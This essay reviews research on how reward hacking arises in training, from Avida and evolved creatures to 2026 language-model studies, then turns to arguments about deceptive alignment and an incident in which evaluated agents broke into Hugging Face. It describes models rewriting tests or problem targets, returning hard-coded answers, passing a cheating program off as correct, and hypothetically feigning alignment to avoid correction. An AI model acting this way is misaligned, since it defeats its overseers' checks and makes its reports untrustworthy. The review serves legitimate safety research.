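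A digital population can find exploits like these without rewarded intermediate steps. EQU did not evolve without such steps because it needed many instructions in a suitable arrangement, while a program that returns an empty list needs almost none. The collection notes that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. When it is, withholding partial credit will delay the intended skill much more than the exploit.

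Closing one loophole may also expose another. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached, but this sometimes rewarded tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy top on a long pole and somersaulted as they fell, which swung the bottom block into the air and raised their scores nearly tenfold.

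*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection, gathers 26 cases from modern machine learning and argues that large pretrained models have not removed these failures and can make them worse. Both collections consist of cases chosen for being surprising, so neither can show how often training produces an exploit. Measuring that requires repeated training runs in which researchers can count the exploits.

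### Can a language model learn to exploit without smaller exploits first?

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that lets researchers do this. A language model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the problem, or changing the test. The researchers kept a separate, correct check that they did not use in training.

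The reward was 1 if the test passed and 0 otherwise, plus a basic reward for correct formatting. Partial exploits earned no reward. The researchers trained eight models this way. Two learned to exploit the reward, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. If exploits were as hard to find as EQU, none of the models should have learned one.

One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, came to use the exploit on about 60 percent of problems, changing the target to match a sum it could already do. A model that can write code and do sums needs to change only one number to find this exploit, so it isn't surprising that two of the eight models did. But the other six had the same opportunity, so training won't always find an exploit just because it is simple. A model that often solves the problem honestly also has less to gain from the exploit.

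Earlier training, such as the distillation that often comes before reinforcement learning, can make the exploit much easier to find. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 15,600 worked answers that passed the test from OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model. About 1.2 percent, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. They trained models that had not learned to exploit the reward on these answers, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, now cheated on 80 to 90 percent of problems at their peak. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated, and some smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

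GRPO's advantage formula helps explain how so few examples could matter. If a model cheated in 1.2 percent of its answers, a group of 16 would contain at least one cheating answer about 18 percent of the time. How strongly training reinforces that answer then depends on how the other 15 answers score.

| Other answers in the group of 16 | Advantage of the one cheating answer |
|---|---|
| 15 fail | 3.87 |
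| 8 solve the problem, 7 fail | 0.88 |

Training therefore strengthens an exploit most on problems that the model cannot otherwise solve. The examples also taught the model to cheat when it could not find a solution, because that is when o4-mini had cheated.

In another experiment, the researchers fixed the number of worked answers at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Three small models began cheating later when that share was 5 percent than when it was 10 or 20 percent, and in two of them cheating also levelled off at a lower rate. The examples also affected which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on the examples, almost always rewrote the test, whereas the 3-billion-parameter model trained with reward alone always changed the problem.

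A model may learn to cheat from a description alone, without examples. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports on four models that learned about their training environment's weaknesses from synthetic documents. All four learned to reward hack during later reinforcement learning, although the instructions did not mention it. In a separate version, the instructions described the weaknesses and sometimes forbade using them. The prohibitions delayed and reduced the exploits but did not prevent them.

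These experiments considerably weaken the inference from Avida. Unrewarded functions soon disappear in Avida, so a population is unlikely to carry over a finished exploit from an earlier environment. But a language model can learn an exploit from its training text, keep using it occasionally, and use it more often once it is rewarded.

Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning increases exploitation in larger models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, the same model after reinforcement learning, on tasks that involve tools. The exploit rate was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. The benchmark paper calls this strong evidence, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, calls it suggestive. "Suggestive" fits better because the result comes from a single pair of models. The comparison also covers only the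 beginning and end of training, so it cannot show whether the exploits grew out of smaller ones.

### What decides when an exploit takes over?

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that when an exploit is already present at a low rate, that rate does not reliably predict how soon training will amplify it. They recorded 325 training runs in which two small Qwen3 models solved programming problems that had a known loophole. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers used the loophole. Models with a higher initial rate sometimes reached the onset much later than models with a lower one.

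Several training choices also changed the onset of exploits. More attempts per problem tended to make it earlier. If an exploit occurs in one attempt in a thousand, a set of 16 attempts will include it 1.6 percent of the time, and a set of 64 will include it 6.2 percent of the time. Training can reinforce the exploit only when it appears in one of those attempts. Extra attempts help a model discover rare correct answers in the same way, so a developer can't easily get that benefit without the added risk.

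Starting with easy problems helped models learn hard graphs and long calculations, but it also led to an earlier onset of the exploit than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the difficult problems come late in training, when correct answers to them are too rare to compete with the exploit. The table above fits their explanation, although they did not test it separately.

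They then built a simulator to predict the onset. For each problem it tracks the probability that the model will answer correctly, use the exploit, or do something else. In simplified form, each simulated training step makes the new probability proportional to

α × old probability + β

where α strengthens or weakens a tendency that the model already has on that problem, and β adds to it. Both depend on the results of the whole batch, so success with an exploit on one problem can make it more likely on another. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the median onset for the larger one with an average error of 11.3 percent across eight new training plans. Estimates from five real runs of each plan had an average error of 23.5 percent, which shows how much luck affects the onset.

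The values of β identify the problems from which exploits spread most strongly. One program for the top-ranked problem, about colouring a grid, stored the answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for every other size. Programs like this were rare at first, much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the visible examples, but they came to dominate. This is probably because storing answers works for any problem with visible examples, while a particular mistake helps with only one problem. In the graph experiments, honest skills had also spread through shared methods.

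Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four problem orders that should delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the share of honest correct answers before it began was slightly higher. So the path to an exploit depends partly on factors unrelated to the exploit itself, as the path to citrate use did in Lenski's bacteria.

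### From checking answers to exploiting the checker

None of these studies shows what a model learns before exploits become common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for these earlier stages in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a model for writing programs. The model received partial credit for each program, equal to the share of an incomplete set of tests that the program passed. The test software had three loopholes. A complete set of tests, which the model was not trained on, showed whether the programs really worked.

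At intervals, the researchers showed the model the same set of example programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong program might pass the tests. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. Each ability had a threshold score, and the model reached these thresholds in order.

| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judges whether a program is correct | 27 |
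| Predicts what the tests will accept | 47 |
| Explains how a wrong program could pass | 103 |
| Exploits make up at least a quarter of its programs, in two checks running | 164 |

The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent, while exploits rose to about 65 percent. In between, programs that passed the training tests but only some of the complete tests became temporarily more common. These programs earned nearly full reward and could be an intermediate step toward the exploits, since they come from writing for the tests and not for the task. But the researchers did not train a comparison model without partial credit, so the experiment can't show whether the exploits would have appeared without it.

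The questions could also partly explain the sequence in the table, because it is easier to recognise why a given wrong program passes than to invent one. In the example the paper traces through training, the model had already used an exploit at step 40. It submitted an object that counts as equal to anything, and explained this as a correct solution. By step 80 it expressed doubt, and by step 140 it stated in its reasoning that the program did not solve the problem but would pass. The model therefore did not need to be able to explain the exploit to use it the first time, though that ability may have helped it use exploits more widely.

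A kind of knockout test supports this more modest claim. The researchers found patterns in the model's internal activity that were associated with the three abilities, and removed them. The exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate measure of programming fell only from 61 to 59 percent. But the removal also reduced the number of partly correct programs written for the tests and increased ordinary failures. The model had apparently learned something useful for passing tests in general, and exploits drew on it, which would make this another case of co-option.

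At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training with different rewards. When they closed two of the three loopholes, exploits of the remaining kind took over. When they based the reward on the share of the complete tests that a program passed, the exploit rate dropped from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent, but the model's answers to the direct questions barely changed. After 80 steps of this better reward, the researchers restored the faulty one, and exploits again made up a quarter of programs after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

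In the harsh changing environment, Avida populations lost EQU when it was penalised but remained a few mutations away from regaining it. Similarly, a better reward can remove an exploit from a model's behaviour while leaving most of what produced it in place. Correcting a reward late in training therefore helps less than starting with the corrected reward.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested language models on series of text games, without training them but with a memory of earlier games. Three models often needed several games to find a planted loophole, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never used it. The memory stored the discovery, so the result doesn't show how training changes a model's weights, but it does show that discovery can be the slow part of learning an exploit.

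### Do exploits spread to other behaviour?

A model could also develop an exploit in a new setting because it learned a related one elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues trained their models on the arithmetic task, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. The models now cheated there too, for instance by copying expected results from the visible tests, though they had not been rewarded for cheating on those problems.

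Beigi and colleagues also gave each saved version of their model questions unrelated to programming that were designed to reveal harmful attitudes. Versions that scored higher on the exploit questions gave more misaligned answers, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Both quantities rise during training, so some correlation would appear even if they were unrelated. The researchers point out that the exploit score rose about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did. This makes a connection more plausible, but the earlier rise may not have caused the later one.

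There is therefore good evidence for transfer between two kinds of programming problem, but weaker evidence for a link from exploits to general misbehaviour. In either case, a behaviour can appear where nobody rewarded it. The Avida organisms that kept EQU only while it was rewarded had no comparable way to carry a habit from one task to another.

### Could training lead to deliberate deception?

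The exploits described so far increase reward immediately. Some researchers also worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model has a different goal from the intended one, behaves well throughout training to keep that goal from being changed, and would act on it once it could do so safely. This seems to require several parts at once, which raises the question of whether training would reward the intermediate steps.

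In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) argues that training could well produce deceptive alignment. Many different models would score equally well in training, and he admits that researchers know little about which of them training tends to find. He therefore makes the argument twice, under different assumptions.

Under the first assumption, the result depends strongly on the order in which a model acquires its traits. Early in training, the model has rough goals that only partly match what its developers want. Correcting those goals directly takes many small changes, each with a small benefit. But if the model comes to care about the distant future and understands that it is in training, it has a reason to do whatever the developers reward in every task, since this protects its goals from further changes. According to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*,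 a summary of the argument, changes in this direction bring large increases in performance.

Under the second assumption, training produces much the same model whatever the order, and it favours simple models. A great many long-term goals would lead a model to behave well in training, and some may be simpler to represent than the goal its developers intended. A deceptive model needs more computation, because it has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal. According to the summary, developers probably couldn't prevent deception by limiting computation, since that would also make models less capable. The summary also describes the claims as somewhat speculative.

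In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton (2023) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He lists four properties that a deceptive model needs: it must pursue goals, care about the long term, understand the goal its developers are training for, and understand its own situation. He expects the model to understand the developers' goal early, because pretraining on human text already teaches it what people mean by instructions and ethical rules. Training can then direct the model towards that goal before it has long-term plans or knows much about its training, so it would already want what its developers want by the time it could deceive anyone.

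The disagreement is largely about how much reward the model already earns when the last part appears. If following instructions already earns it 95 percent of the available reward, switching to deception can add at most 5 percentage points, so Hubinger's large increase is impossible. If the model's rough goals earn only 60 percent, the switch could add up to 40.

In Avida, the parts of a complex feature can accumulate because each is useful for something else. Deception needs planning and knowledge of AI training, which are both useful for ordinary work, so the lack of any reward for deception does not rule it out. But EQU, the complex feature in Avida, spread because it multiplied an organism's merit by 32. A deceptive model gets no more reward than an honest one that does the same work, so reward alone cannot favour it over the honest model.

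The experiment by Beigi and colleagues gives Wheaton some support, since the model could judge whether programs were correct before it could explain how to cheat. But it still cheated once cheating earned more reward. This doesn't refute Wheaton, whose argument is not about models that simply seek reward, but it shows that a model can understand a goal early without adopting it, and his conclusion requires the model to adopt it. An estimate below 1 percent also requires the favourable order to hold in nearly every case, and he supports it with reasoning about training, not with measurements of when the four properties appear. Hubinger's argument has the same weakness, but he claims less precision.

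A model that behaves better when tested may be deceptive in Hubinger's sense, or it may only have learned a response to the signs of a test. Ofria's organisms evolved such a response without having goals or any understanding of the experiment. They stopped reproducing when tested and resumed afterwards because selection had removed the organisms that responded differently.

### The Hugging Face incident

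In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on computer security skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in August.

How the finished models behaved does not by itself show where the behaviour came from. The agents might have learned smaller exploits first, applied a general skill at investigating computer systems, or drawn on something in their pretraining text. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing saved versions of the models from different stages of training, as Beigi and colleagues did with theirs. Deng and colleagues mention the incident only to illustrate how hard it is to close every loophole in advance, and it supports that claim much better than it supports any account of how training produced the behaviour.
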